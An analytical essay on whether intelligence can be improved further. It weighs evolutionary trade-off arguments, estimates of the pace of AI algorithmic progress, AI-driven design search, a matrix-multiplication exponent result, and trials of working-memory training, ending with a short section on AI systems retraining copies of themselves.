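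The neuropsychologist Alexander Luria described a real case of such a trade-off in a man named Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit but who struggled to remember faces because he noticed how they changed with every expression. One unusual case doesn't show that better memory normally has this drawback. The positive correlations between mental abilities that underlie the idea of general intelligence also count against trade-offs as the main explanation for differences between people. If people differed mostly in how they divided a fixed resource, those who were strong in one ability would tend to be weak in others.

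### Algernon's law

Yudkowsky (1996) stated the pessimistic argument in *Algernon's Law*: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The name comes from the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, who becomes brilliant after brain surgery and then declines. The essayist Gwern Branwen calls it the Algernon argument. According to *What is Algernon's Law?*, some people treat it as a strict law and others as a loose guideline. Yudkowsky offered it as a guideline for anyone planning to alter a brain, and wrote that it "isn't absolute".

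The argument applies only to improvements that are both "simple" and "major", because evolution may have missed other kinds. A small improvement may have hardly affected survival, and a complicated one may have needed many mutations at once. *The evolutionary argument against cognitive enhancement research is weak* (JanBrauner, 2019) offers iodine supplements and coffee as counterexamples, but iodine helps people who lack it, and the benefits of coffee are small.

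*Nootropics and Algernon's Law* argues that a drawback can explain why an enhancement never evolved only if the drawback is inherent in the benefit. If a drug sharpened thinking but happened to damage the liver, a similar chemical that didn't harm the liver could have evolved, so the damage would not explain why we lack the sharper thinking.

One objection to the law is that evolution finds only local optima, designs that any small change would make worse but a larger change might improve. For example, the ε4 variant of the APOE gene raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but reduces childhood diarrhoea and may protect the developing brain. Doctors might one day keep the variant active in childhood and silence it later, which evolution has not done. The law still holds for simple changes, because those fail at a local optimum, but more complicated changes might work. Yudkowsky recognised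 this and suggested that people could design packages of changes that work together, even if each would be harmful alone.

Another objection is that selection favoured reproduction, which is not what most people want from their intelligence. Yudkowsky speculated that people get bored and burn out because unlimited devotion to a project would often have been a poor way to leave descendants. A researcher might want to remove that limit. The objection is sound, but it applies only where human goals differ from what helped our ancestors reproduce. Remembering where food is and working out what a rival intends were useful to them too, so selection would have tended to improve much of what people now value.

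The wide range of human intelligence is harder to reconcile with a strict version of the law. About one person in 44 has an IQ of 130 or more, and most of them have no obvious defect as a result. Higher scores tend to accompany better health and higher incomes. Perhaps the drawbacks of higher intelligence were a need for extra calories and more difficult births, which matter less today. Harmful mutations may also keep arising faster than selection can remove them, in which case many brains work less well than the existing design allows.

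This range shows that brains can work far better than average, but not that there is a simple way to make them do so. No common gene variant accounts for more than a tiny part of the differences in intelligence between people, so a drug that copied the effect of one variant would probably achieve little. But the law gives little reason to expect that selecting embryos for many such variants at once would fail.

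### Which enhancements remain plausible

The evolutionary argument is strongest against claims that a pill or electrical stimulation can produce a large, general gain in intelligence by slightly adjusting a healthy brain. Small gains remain plausible, as do larger gains in one ability that come with a loss in another. The argument is much weaker against changes that use resources our ancestors lacked, such as slightly longer brain growth supported by plentiful food and safe surgery. It also doesn't rule out implants or a coordinated redesign of many genes. The main obstacle to these is that nobody understands the brain well enough to do them safely.

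If a possible improvement to an AI system has not been made, the reason may be that nobody has tried it. That explanation is much more plausible for a recent design than for a brain that evolved over millions of years. AI developers can also change many parts at once, whereas evolution needs every intermediate version to survive and reproduce. Engineers still have to balance energy, size and noise in hardware, since very small transistors become unreliable much as very thin axons do. But they can switch to new materials or start again with a different layout.

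## How much room for improvement is left in AI designs

The transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, dates from 2017, so engineers have had less than ten years to tune it. That suggests plenty of room for improvement, though even a new design may be close to its limit. If every intelligent system has to give up some abilities to gain others, AI developers could run out of worthwhile changes, as evolution seems to have done.

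### Kelly and Hoel on trade-offs

Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the magazine Wired, and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel both think that trade-offs will hold AI back. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post that criticises their view, quotes Kelly's comparison of a general mind to a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs but none of them very well. Kelly also asks what evidence there is that the limit of intelligence is far above our level rather than at it or just beyond it.

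Hoel compares mental abilities to a set of sliders, most of them linked so that pushing one up pulls others down. Better attention might mean worse memory, for example, and some savants have one extraordinary talent but severe difficulties elsewhere. Kelly and Hoel both think that combining many abilities in one mind has drawbacks, and that these grow as the mind becomes more general. If people already balance their abilities well, an AI could beat them at particular tasks but not at everything, and a specialised AI could always beat a general one at its speciality.

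The blog post accepts that nothing can be best at everything, but argues that most human trade-offs come from being an animal. Brains have to run on little energy, fit through a birth canal and cope with noisy neurons. Our ancestors also needed to be likeable and get help from others, which sometimes served them better than working a problem out. An AI faces none of these demands, so its designers could give up abilities that people can't do without and use the resources for reasoning.

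An AI could also change its settings from task to task. It could use some settings to look for ideas and others to check them, so a trade-off such as the one between memory and creativity would apply only within each step.

The reply is convincing about where human limits come from, but less so when it predicts that the limits of silicon will matter only once AI is far ahead of us, because it offers no measurements to support this. AI has trade-offs too, since larger networks need more memory and longer reasoning takes more time. But Kelly gives no evidence that the limit is near the human level either, and the positive correlations between people's mental abilities are hard to reconcile with Hoel's sliders.

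The brain is some evidence that AI designs could be better. It runs on only about 20 watts. *AI self-improvement is possible*, a forum post, points out that language models train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and concludes that people must use better learning algorithms. This comparison is not quite fair, because children also learn from sight, touch and conversation, and evolution gave them a head start. Still, it suggests that AI systems could learn from much less data than they do now, though it doesn't show how hard it would be to find a method for doing so.

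### How fast AI methods are improving

Algorithmic progress means reaching the same performance with less compute. If a new method needs a quarter of the compute that an old one needed, the gain is 4. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also measures progress the other way round, as the rise in capability at a fixed amount of training compute. To turn a total gain into a yearly rate, researchers take a root:

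yearly factor = (total gain)^(1/years)

A total gain of 1,000 over ten years, for instance, is a factor of about 2 a year.

Before 2025, the standard estimate came from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which implied that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Recent estimates vary much more. Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI guesses a factor of 10 in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates to get a factor of 2.5 (0.92 on a logarithmic scale). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6. The highest figure, a possible factor of 60, comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

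| Source | What it estimates | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Mainly the compute needed to run a model | 2.5 | 1.5 to 7.5 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Compute for equal performance | – | 2 to 6 |
| Epoch AI | All training compute | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Training compute needed to catch up with earlier models | 60 | – |

If efficiency improves by a factor of 2.5 a year, a result that costs $100 million in computing today will cost $16 million in two years. If it improves by a factor of 10 a year, the same result will cost $1 million. Tadepalli found that the rate of efficiency progress was the largest source of uncertainty in a forecast of whether AI progress will become self-sustaining.

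Researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three halving times that look almost identical, at about six to eight months. One is for the compute needed for training, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third is based on the falling price of running open models, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

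Scarce data also make progress hard to measure. In one common method, researchers choose a level of capability, find models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line through them. A few unusual models can produce absurd results. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

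Researchers can instead fit a statistical model to all the data at once, but this requires assumptions about how progress works. Ho acknowledges that in one of his models he assumed every company's methods were equally good at any given time, which is clearly false. According to a critic he cites, correcting this could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower. Most estimates also miss much of the progress in post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason or follow instructions.

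Catching up is also easier than moving ahead, because developers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. But somebody had to train the larger model first, so a high catch-up rate doesn't mean that the best models are improving equally fast. Distillation may not explain all of the high estimates, since some studies that tried to exclude it also found very fast progress.

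Despite these problems, the compute needed for a given performance has probably been falling severalfold each year. Even at 1.5 times a year, the bottom of Tadepalli's range, efficiency would improve 58-fold over ten years.

### Where the gains came from

Ho found a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency puzzling when he compared GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3. The models came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient. Yet it is still a transformer, and its many refinements don't look like a millionfold improvement.

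Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues investigated the same puzzle experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They wanted to know which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the 2024 estimate implied for 2012 to 2023. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text as well as before.

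Most components brought less than a twofold gain. The researchers also compared the modern transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design that reads text one word at a time and that transformers replaced. Together, all the changes they tested brought a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even with generous published figures for better data and other changes the team had not tested, the total gain stayed below 100-fold.

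The missing gains depended on scale. When the researchers trained networks of many sizes, the transformer's advantage grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They then extended the two trends to about 1.3 × 10^22 arithmetic operations, the level that a typical notable model had reached by 2023, though the largest training runs used more.

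| Change | Gain at 2023 levels of compute | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

The shares are calculated with logarithms because the gains multiply. The second change came from a correction to the rules developers used to divide compute between model size and training data. An influential 2020 rule put too much compute into model size, and in 2022 researchers found that size and data should grow together. This mistake also wasted more compute as models grew.

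The total 3,360-fold gain in efficiency equals a factor of 2.1 a year, and 88% of it comes from two changes. After companies adopted transformers, their measured efficiency relative to an LSTM kept rising as they bought more compute, even in years when they invented little. Primate brains differ from rodent brains in a similar way, since the advantage of the primate design grows with brain size.

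The measured rate of progress therefore depends on which design is used for comparison. Suppose a company trains ever larger transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, in which each word passes through only part of the network. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs would grow by about 63% a year, but they would stay about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the growth rate by that measure would be zero.

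This differs from *From AGI to ASI*, where Genewein and colleagues attribute the gains mostly to many small changes that add up. The 2024 estimate also gave the transformer only about 20% of the credit, with the caveat that this might be too low. Gundlach and colleagues have more direct evidence, because they trained the competing designs themselves. But their largest networks had only about 29 million weights, and they extrapolated the LSTM results across roughly five orders of magnitude of compute. When they varied the assumed difference between the trends by 25% in either direction, the two big changes still got most of the credit, though the exact gains could change considerably.

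Their total also falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data could explain much of this gap, and Ho suspects that data account for most recent progress. Gundlach is more cautious in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy matched a large version of GPT-2 on one test with less than a third of the text that OpenAI probably used, but he also avoided repeating the text many times. Gundlach thinks better text alone may explain a gain of only a factor of 2 to 4.

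If most gains need ever larger training runs, an AI trying to improve itself with fixed compute will progress more slowly than the historical rate suggests. However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected their compute to grow. With fixed compute, people or AI systems might look for methods that work well in small runs instead.

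A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun gives some idea of how much efficiency can improve at a fixed model size. Contestants try to train a model with about 124 million weights to a set level of accuracy in record time, using the same data and the same eight chips. Gundlach estimates that efficiency at this scale improved by a factor of 1.6 a year between 2019 and 2026, so progress continues without larger models, though more slowly than most headline estimates suggest.

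Most new records beat the previous one only modestly, and the contest's founder expects that some of the tricks won't work in larger models. Gundlach thinks the contest will eventually reach a limit, but that efficiency could improve by several more orders of magnitude first, especially if contestants can make larger changes to the architecture.

Transformers may therefore be at something like an early local optimum. Refinements still help, but much less than the original switch to transformers did. Large future gains may depend on finding another design whose advantage grows with scale, and nobody can predict when that will happen.

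### AI systems that search for better designs

AI systems now do some of this searching themselves. The most common approach is a loop:

1. An engineer supplies a working program and a way of scoring it.
2. A language model reads earlier versions with their scores and writes a new version.
3. The system runs the new version and gives it a score.
4. The system keeps the best versions, and often some unusual ones, as starting points for further changes.

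The loop resembles evolution, except that a language model can make deliberate changes instead of random ones, and the system can keep a weak version because it may lead to a useful one.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, released in 2025, found a better way to assign jobs to computers in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. It also sped up one important piece of Gemini's training code by 23%. This shortened training by only 1%, which implies that the code had taken up about a twentieth of the training time. Genewein and colleagues add that AlphaEvolve improved circuits for production chips.

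These one-time gains are useful, but they don't grow. Google saves the same 1% in every later training run. AlphaEvolve would have to find about 70 separate 1% savings to double the speed of training, and the overlap Gundlach and colleagues measured suggests it might need more.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI presented in 2025, came closer to sustained improvement. It is a coding agent that edits its own code and tests each new version on programming problems. Over 80 rounds, its score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on a test in several programming languages. Its changes included better tools for viewing and editing files, and a procedure for producing several solutions and choosing between them.

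The gains built on one another. The system did worse when the researchers stopped it from using its improved versions to make further changes, or when they made it work only from the latest version instead of a collection of earlier ones. But the language model inside the agent never changed. Better tools can help a model use the ability it has, but at some point the model limits performance. A percentage score also can't rise above 100%, so the results don't show how long the improvement would have lasted.

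In 2026 the evaluation organisation METR tried AI agents on the NanoGPT contest, where it estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour (METR, 2026). After spending more than $10,000 on runs with agents, it put their "expenditure horizon", its measure for comparing them with human effort, at between $0 and $3,000, or at most about the cost of a single 1% improvement by people. These preliminary results give little sign that agents had already made this kind of research cheap.

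Search works best when scoring is quick and reliable. A computer can time a program in seconds, and a proof checker can confirm a proof. New architectures are harder to judge because the best ones may look ordinary in a small experiment. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some designs might even do worse than existing ones at small scales but better at large ones. A search that relied on small experiments would discard these designs, and testing every idea at full size would soon use up the available compute.

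### Matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplication shows how much room for improvement can remain after a long human search, and how that room can run out. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying matrices makes up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. The ordinary method takes n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices, or eight for two 2-by-2 matrices.

In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen set out to prove that multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices takes at least eight multiplications, and instead found a way to do it with seven (Quanta Magazine, 2021). The saving compounds for larger matrices, because a programmer can cut a large matrix into four blocks, treat the blocks as the entries of a 2-by-2 matrix, and repeat the process inside each block. For matrices with 1,024 rows, ten rounds of cutting reduce the number of multiplications from 8^10, about 1.07 billion, to 7^10, about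 282 million.

Strassen's method takes about n^2.81 operations to multiply two n × n matrices. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that any method can approach. It can't be less than 2, because the answer alone has n^2 entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

By 1987 mathematicians had lowered the best known exponent for matrix multiplication to about 2.376. A computer scientist told Quanta Magazine (2024) that improvements after that were small and extremely hard to obtain. By 2026 the record was 2.371177. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs. Applying it repeatedly gives an exponent of 2.79, which is better than Strassen's but far from the record.

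AI then made a much larger advance. OpenAI's collection of machine-generated mathematics included an exponent below 2.258 in late September 2026 and a method reaching 9/4, or 2.25, on 2 October (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). The original proof showed that such a method exists without constructing it. Human researchers soon supplied explicit versions, including those in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026).

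Pass's version starts with polynomials, expressions such as 2 + 3z + z². It packs the inputs for c + 2 products of polynomials into only c multiplications. When the results are added together, most of the unwanted terms cancel, which leaves a gap where an extra answer fits. The packing makes the polynomials slightly longer, so the method gains products but pays for the extra length. Pass repeats the step in many variables to compound the gain, and can get as close as he likes to the exponent

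(3/2) × ln(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / ln(1 + 2/c)

The top of the fraction reflects the extra length and the bottom reflects the extra products. Larger packings give lower exponents, but the improvement soon slows.

| c | Exponent |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.367 |
| 100 | 2.261 |
| 1,000 | 2.251 |
| Limit as c grows | 2.25 |

A packing with c = 10 already beats the best result from decades of earlier work. But for large c, the two logarithms get close to 3/c and 2/c, so their ratio approaches 3/2 and the exponent approaches 9/4, and no choice of c gives an exponent below 9/4.

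On 24 November, OpenAI published a proof that no method can do better, even a completely different one. The proof assumes that a faster method exists and uses it to repeatedly shrink certain networks that check whether all the words in a list are different. The networks would eventually become smaller than the minimum size set by a separate result, which is impossible. OpenAI also formalised the value of the exponent in the proof checker Lean, for methods that add, subtract and multiply. Maier explains that allowing division makes no difference for ordinary numbers, because Strassen showed in 1973 how to remove it without changing the exponent.

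People were not close to the limit, even after almost forty years of tiny improvements. The exponent could still fall by about 0.12, and AI achieved that reduction within weeks. This counts against Kelly's suggestion that human performance may already be near the maximum. However, the limit was also higher than the 2 that many experts had expected, and now that AI has reached it, no amount of intelligence can lower the exponent further. This is the most extreme form of Thorstad's argument that ideas get harder to find.

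### Why the new method need not speed up real chips

An exponent describes how the work grows as matrices become very large. It ignores any constant that multiplies the work, and Pass describes the constants in his method as enormous. Suppose that the new method takes K × n^2.25 operations and the ordinary one takes n³. The new method is faster only when

n > K^(4/3)

If K were a million, it would have an advantage only for matrices with at least 100 million rows. A square matrix with 100 million rows would hold 10 quadrillion numbers and take up about 20,000 terabytes at two bytes per number. The matrices in language models typically have thousands or tens of thousands of rows.

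Counting multiplications also leaves out the time a chip spends moving numbers between memory and its arithmetic circuits. Designers have built AI chips around the ordinary method, which uses memory in a regular pattern. A method with fewer multiplications but more additions and data movement can take longer, so even Strassen's much simpler method is often no faster on these chips.

For the same reasons, the lower bound on multiplying large matrices is unlikely to restrict AI soon. Real chips use methods far above the bound, and AlphaEvolve's 23% improvement came from dividing up the same kind of multiplication more efficiently. Developers can also reduce how much multiplication a model needs, which the theorem doesn't limit. A mixture-of-experts model skips most of its network for each word, and this roughly halves the compute needed for the same performance, according to the estimate that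 Gundlach and colleagues use.

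## Brain training and gains that do not spread

People who practise a mental task nearly always get better at it, and much of the gain can last for months. But a better score at a memory game is of little use unless people also improve at other tasks. Psychologists call improvement on similar tasks near transfer, and improvement on very different tasks far transfer. Brain training could raise general intelligence only through far transfer.

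### The dual n-back task

The exercise that raised the most hope is the dual n-back task, which trains working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Thompson, Waskom and colleagues (2013), in *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, describe how it works:

1. A square appears at one of eight positions on a screen while a voice reads out a letter. Both last half a second.
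2. The player has 2.5 seconds to compare them with the square and the letter from n steps earlier.
3. The player presses one key if the letter matches and another if the position matches.
4. After n + 20 steps, the program adjusts the difficulty. It raises n by one if the player made at most two errors on the letters and at most two on the positions, and lowers n by one after more than five errors.

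For example, if n is 2 and the letters are B, F, B, Q, the second B is a match and the Q is not. The player has to remember the last two letters and positions, in order, and replace the oldest ones at every step. The task never becomes easy because n keeps rising.

In 2008, the psychologist Susanne Jaeggi and her colleagues reported that this exercise raised fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Their volunteers trained for about 25 minutes a day for 8 to 19 days. Before and after the training, they took a test in which they chose the missing pattern in a grid. According to *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues, 2023), the trained volunteers improved more than untrained ones, and those who trained for more days improved more. Thompson and colleagues put the effect at about 0.65 standard deviations, which would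 be almost 10 points on a full IQ test. That is three times the average effect of methylphenidate.

The result was plausible because people with good working memories also tend to reason well. Hagemann and colleagues cite an analysis of 86 samples that found an average correlation of 0.48 between working memory and intelligence. Estimates of the correlation with fluid intelligence reach 0.72 or 0.85 when researchers combine several tests of each ability to remove the quirks of any single test. The link is also easy to explain, since someone solving a grid puzzle has to remember several possible rules while checking them.

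But the 2008 study had weaknesses. The untrained volunteers had no contact with the researchers between the two tests, so the trained volunteers may have improved because they expected to or tried harder. The study also measured fluid intelligence with only one kind of puzzle. And the trained volunteers did not improve on reading span, a different working memory test, which is odd if their working memories had grown.

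### The failed replication

Thompson and colleagues repeated the experiment with stronger controls. They split 58 young adults into three groups with similar scores on Raven's matrices, a standard grid puzzle test. Twenty trained on the dual n-back. Another 19 trained on a visual task in which they followed four dots among twelve identical ones, and the dots sped up as the trainees improved. The other 19 only took the tests.

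Both training groups practiced for about 40 minutes a day for 20 days. The researchers paid them, sent them encouraging emails and told them the exercise might make them smarter. The dot-tracking group was therefore an active control, a group that does something else demanding and has similar reasons to expect a benefit. A passive control group only takes the tests.

Both groups became much better at what they practised. The n-back players went from an average n of 3.2 to 5.1, about as much progress as in 2008, and the dot trackers could follow dots moving 69% faster. Among the participants who came back six months later, most of this improvement remained. The other tests showed a different pattern:

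| Test | n-back group | Dot-tracking group | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the n-back task | 1.09 → 2.60 | 1.14 → 1.38 | 1.15 → 1.41 |
| Remembering letters while checking sums | 47.4 → 58.5 | 47.0 → 51.7 | 51.6 → 60.1 |
| Raven's matrices (out of 17) | 13.3 → 13.2 | 13.6 → 13.3 | 13.3 → 12.7 |

The middle row shows why control groups matter. The n-back players gained 11 points at remembering letters, but people with no training gained 8.5, probably from having taken the test before, so the gain is weak evidence of near transfer. Nobody improved on Raven's matrices. The dot trackers improved on another puzzle test, but not clearly more than the untrained group, and with so many tests, one such result could easily be chance.

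Other trials have failed to find the benefit. In one that Hagemann and colleagues describe, participants scored slightly lower on six of eight tests of fluid intelligence after 20 sessions of n-back training. Lawlor-Savage and Goghari's *Dual N-Back Working Memory Training in Healthy Adults* (2016) reports no gain in working memory, speed or fluid intelligence among 57 people aged 30 to 60 after five weeks of either n-back or processing speed training. Thompson and colleagues cite a British online experiment in which 11,430 people trained for six weeks and improved at every task they practised, but not at any of the other tasks.

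### What the pooled trials show

*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) is the largest summary of this research. It is a second-order meta-analysis, which pools the results of existing meta-analyses, and it covers 1,555 measured effects from 332 groups totaling almost 22,000 participants. The first two of its three analyses looked at near and far transfer from working memory training. The third added far transfer from video games, music lessons, chess and "exergames", which combine mental games with physical exercise. Sala and colleagues calculated each average four ways, with and without passive controls and with and without a correction for publication bias.

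| Analysis | Samples | All trials | Active controls only | Corrected for publication bias | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near transfer, working memory training | 99 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Far transfer, working memory training | 119 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Far transfer, all types of training | 233 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Near transfer remains after both adjustments, and it was larger in children than in adults. Far transfer is small before the adjustments and disappears after them. It also varied little more than chance would produce between types of training or age groups, so there is no sign that one programme works while the rest fail.

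The figure is exactly zero partly because Sala and colleagues generally used whichever estimate was closest to zero when the correction for publication bias gave no clear sign of a positive effect. This rule sometimes replaced a negative estimate, so it did not always count against training. The conclusion does not depend on the rule, because the average in trials with active controls was only 0.03 or 0.04 before any correction. There is much less evidence on chess than on the rest, with three samples that had an active control.

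*Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies* found a similar pattern among older adults. Of nine trials with an active control, six reported near transfer and one reported far transfer.

### Were the trials too small?

Bogg and Lasecki (2015), in *Reliable gains?*, examined an earlier meta-analysis of 24 n-back samples that had found an average gain in fluid intelligence of 0.24 standard deviations, or 3.6 IQ points. The trials had about 20 people per group. Bogg and Lasecki calculated that a trial of that size has only an 11% chance of producing a statistically significant result if the true effect is 0.24. Their calculation leaves out the added precision from testing people before and after training, but that isn't enough to make such a small trial reliable.

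The trial by Thompson and colleagues has the same problem. It could probably have detected an effect as large as the one from 2008. They also say it could have detected an effect of 0.27, which looks optimistic with about 20 people per group.

Small samples weaken the positive results just as much. When most trials are too small to detect a modest effect, luck has usually exaggerated the gain in those that report a significant one. Sala and colleagues estimate that a trial needs about 175 people per group to detect an effect of 0.30 reliably, and almost none has had that many.

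Pooling many small trials gives a much more precise estimate than any one of them. Across 70 samples that compared working memory training with an active control, the average far transfer was 0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.07. The top of that range is about one IQ point. Small samples are a good reason to distrust a single failed replication, but all these trials together are unlikely to have missed a large benefit.

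### Do active controls make a difference?

Sala and colleagues attribute the drop from 0.12 to 0.03 mostly to placebo effects, gains that come from expecting to improve. Au, Gibson and colleagues, including Jaeggi, dispute this in *Quantifying the Difference between Active and Passive Control Groups in Cognitive Interventions* (2020). Across 34 meta-analyses, they found that training beat active controls by almost as much (0.31) as it beat passive controls (0.34). In 42 papers whose experiments included both kinds of control, the active controls did better than the passive ones by 0.058, which was not statistically significant.

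The second comparison is better because the two control groups took the same tests in the same experiment. If placebo effects were large, the active controls should have done clearly better. Au and colleagues suggest that either placebo effects are small in this field or the usual control activities fail to produce them.

Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, reply that Au and colleagues mixed near and far transfer, included overlapping meta-analyses, and counted some undemanding activities as active controls. The first objection matters most to the claim that training works. An average advantage of 0.31 over active controls is weak evidence that training raises intelligence if many of the tests resembled the training, and some participants had conditions such as ADHD or schizophrenia.

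The objection is weaker against the comparison between active and passive controls. On tests of fluid intelligence alone, Au and colleagues found that active controls outperformed passive ones by only 0.023. But the uncertainty runs from about −0.11 to 0.16, so a placebo effect of 0.09 is still possible, which would be enough to explain the drop that Sala and colleagues saw. Au and colleagues also found that the trained groups themselves improved less in n-back studies with active controls, and nobody has explained why.

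Placebo effects may therefore be a weaker explanation than Sala and colleagues suggest. But even if passive controls were adequate, the average far-transfer effect would be 0.12 standard deviations, or less than two IQ points, before any correction for publication bias.

### The ACTIVE trial and dementia

The most encouraging recent result concerns dementia and comes from the ACTIVE trial. The trial began in 1998 and randomly assigned 2,802 Americans aged 65 or over to training in memory, reasoning or speed of processing, or to no training. The speed group practised finding objects on a screen and taking in increasingly complex displays in less and less time. Each course had up to ten sessions over five to six weeks, and some people received booster sessions about one and three years later.

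*Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years* (Coe, Miller and colleagues, 2026) linked 2,021 of the participants to their health insurance records. Over 20 years, doctors diagnosed dementia in 49% of the control group. The rate of diagnosis was 25% lower among people who had speed training and boosters than among the controls (95% confidence interval 5% to 41% lower). Speed training without boosters made no difference, and neither memory nor reasoning training had a significant effect.

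This comparison probably overstates the benefit of the boosters. Only people who had completed at least eight of the first ten sessions could receive them, and people that diligent may differ from the average control in other ways. A fairer comparison includes only people who qualified, since boosters were randomly assigned among them. The rate was 19% lower in those who got boosters than in those who did not, and the confidence interval just reached zero. Coe and colleagues also left the boosters out of their preregistered analysis plan, an omission they describe as an oversight. The finding is promising for a treatment that takes less than 25 hours, but it needs confirmation.

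Even if it is right, delaying dementia lets people keep their existing abilities for longer, which is a great benefit but does not raise their intelligence. ACTIVE's results on ability itself fit those of the other trials. Soon after training, 87% of the speed group and 74% of the reasoning group had reliably improved at the ability they practised, and these gains were still measurable ten years later. Yet Gobet and Sala reviewed ACTIVE along with commercial programmes and found no compelling evidence of far transfer to other mental tests or to skills in daily life.

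### Why the gains stay put

Much of what people learn from a task applies only to that task. The n-back players in Thompson's trial often imagined each letter inside the square that appeared with it, so that they had one thing to remember instead of two. This trick does not help with a puzzle that has no letters and squares. The players settled on their strategies within days but kept improving for weeks, so strategies do not explain all of the improvement. The later improvement did not spread to other tasks either.

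A theory that Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed in 1901 predicts this. It holds that a skill transfers to another task only to the extent that the two share elements. Analytic geometry helps with calculus because the subjects overlap, while Latin grammar doesn't help. Even near transfer may come from tricks that work on both tasks. Sala and colleagues favour this explanation because a real increase in working memory should have improved reasoning as well.

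The correlation between working memory and reasoning misled people because it does not show that improving one will improve the other. Suppose that each score is the sum of a shared ability, G, and a part that belongs only to that task:

memory score = G + M

reasoning score = G + R

If G, M and R vary independently and by equal amounts from person to person, the two scores will have a correlation of 0.5, which is what Thompson and colleagues found between n-back and Raven's scores before training. If practice then raises M by two standard deviations, the memory score rises by 1.4 of its own standard deviations, a large improvement, but the reasoning score does not change. To raise both, training would have to change G. The same arithmetic could apply to a neural network whose scores on different tasks are correlated, because it does not depend on neurons.

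The model is too simple in one respect, because working memory does seem to contribute directly to reasoning. Hagemann and colleagues asked people to solve grid puzzles while doing a second task that occupied the part of working memory that directs attention. Their scores fell, and the interference accounted for 15% of the differences in performance. If overloading working memory makes reasoning worse, we might expect enlarging it to make reasoning better. Training doesn't help, most likely because it barely changes working memory capacity. It is also possible that a shortage of working memory hurts reasoning more than a surplus helps.

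People who start with low scores often gain the most after training, which some researchers take as evidence that training works for certain people and that the average hides their gains. But a person who scores unusually badly on one day will tend to score better on the next with no training at all. Gobet and Sala add that if some people truly gained and the average effect was zero, training must have harmed others, which nobody has reason to expect. In Thompson's trial, the people who improved most at the n-back did no better on the other tests than those who improved least.

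Sala and colleagues call the lack of far transfer "an invariant of human cognition". That claim goes further than their evidence, which comes mostly from short courses in a narrow range of tasks. Thompson's volunteers trained for about 13 hours, whereas schooling, which does raise intelligence test scores, takes years and covers many subjects.

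## AI systems that retrain themselves

Practice changes the connections in a person's brain, but nobody can copy those changes into another brain or undo them. Training an AI changes its weights, which developers keep in a file. They can train a copy, compare it with the original, and go back to the original if the copy is worse.

### What access to the weights allows

Developers can try risky changes on copies of a model and delete the copies that don't improve. If one change in ten improves a model, a developer who tries ten different changes, each on a separate copy, has a 65% chance of at least one improvement (1 − 0.9^10). A person who tried ten such changes on their own brain could not discard the ones that failed.

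Genewein and colleagues add that identical copies of a model can pool what they learn by averaging the adjustments computed in each copy's training. A thousand copies that each practised a different skill could in principle combine all the skills in a single model, whereas a thousand people doing the same would each end up with one skill.

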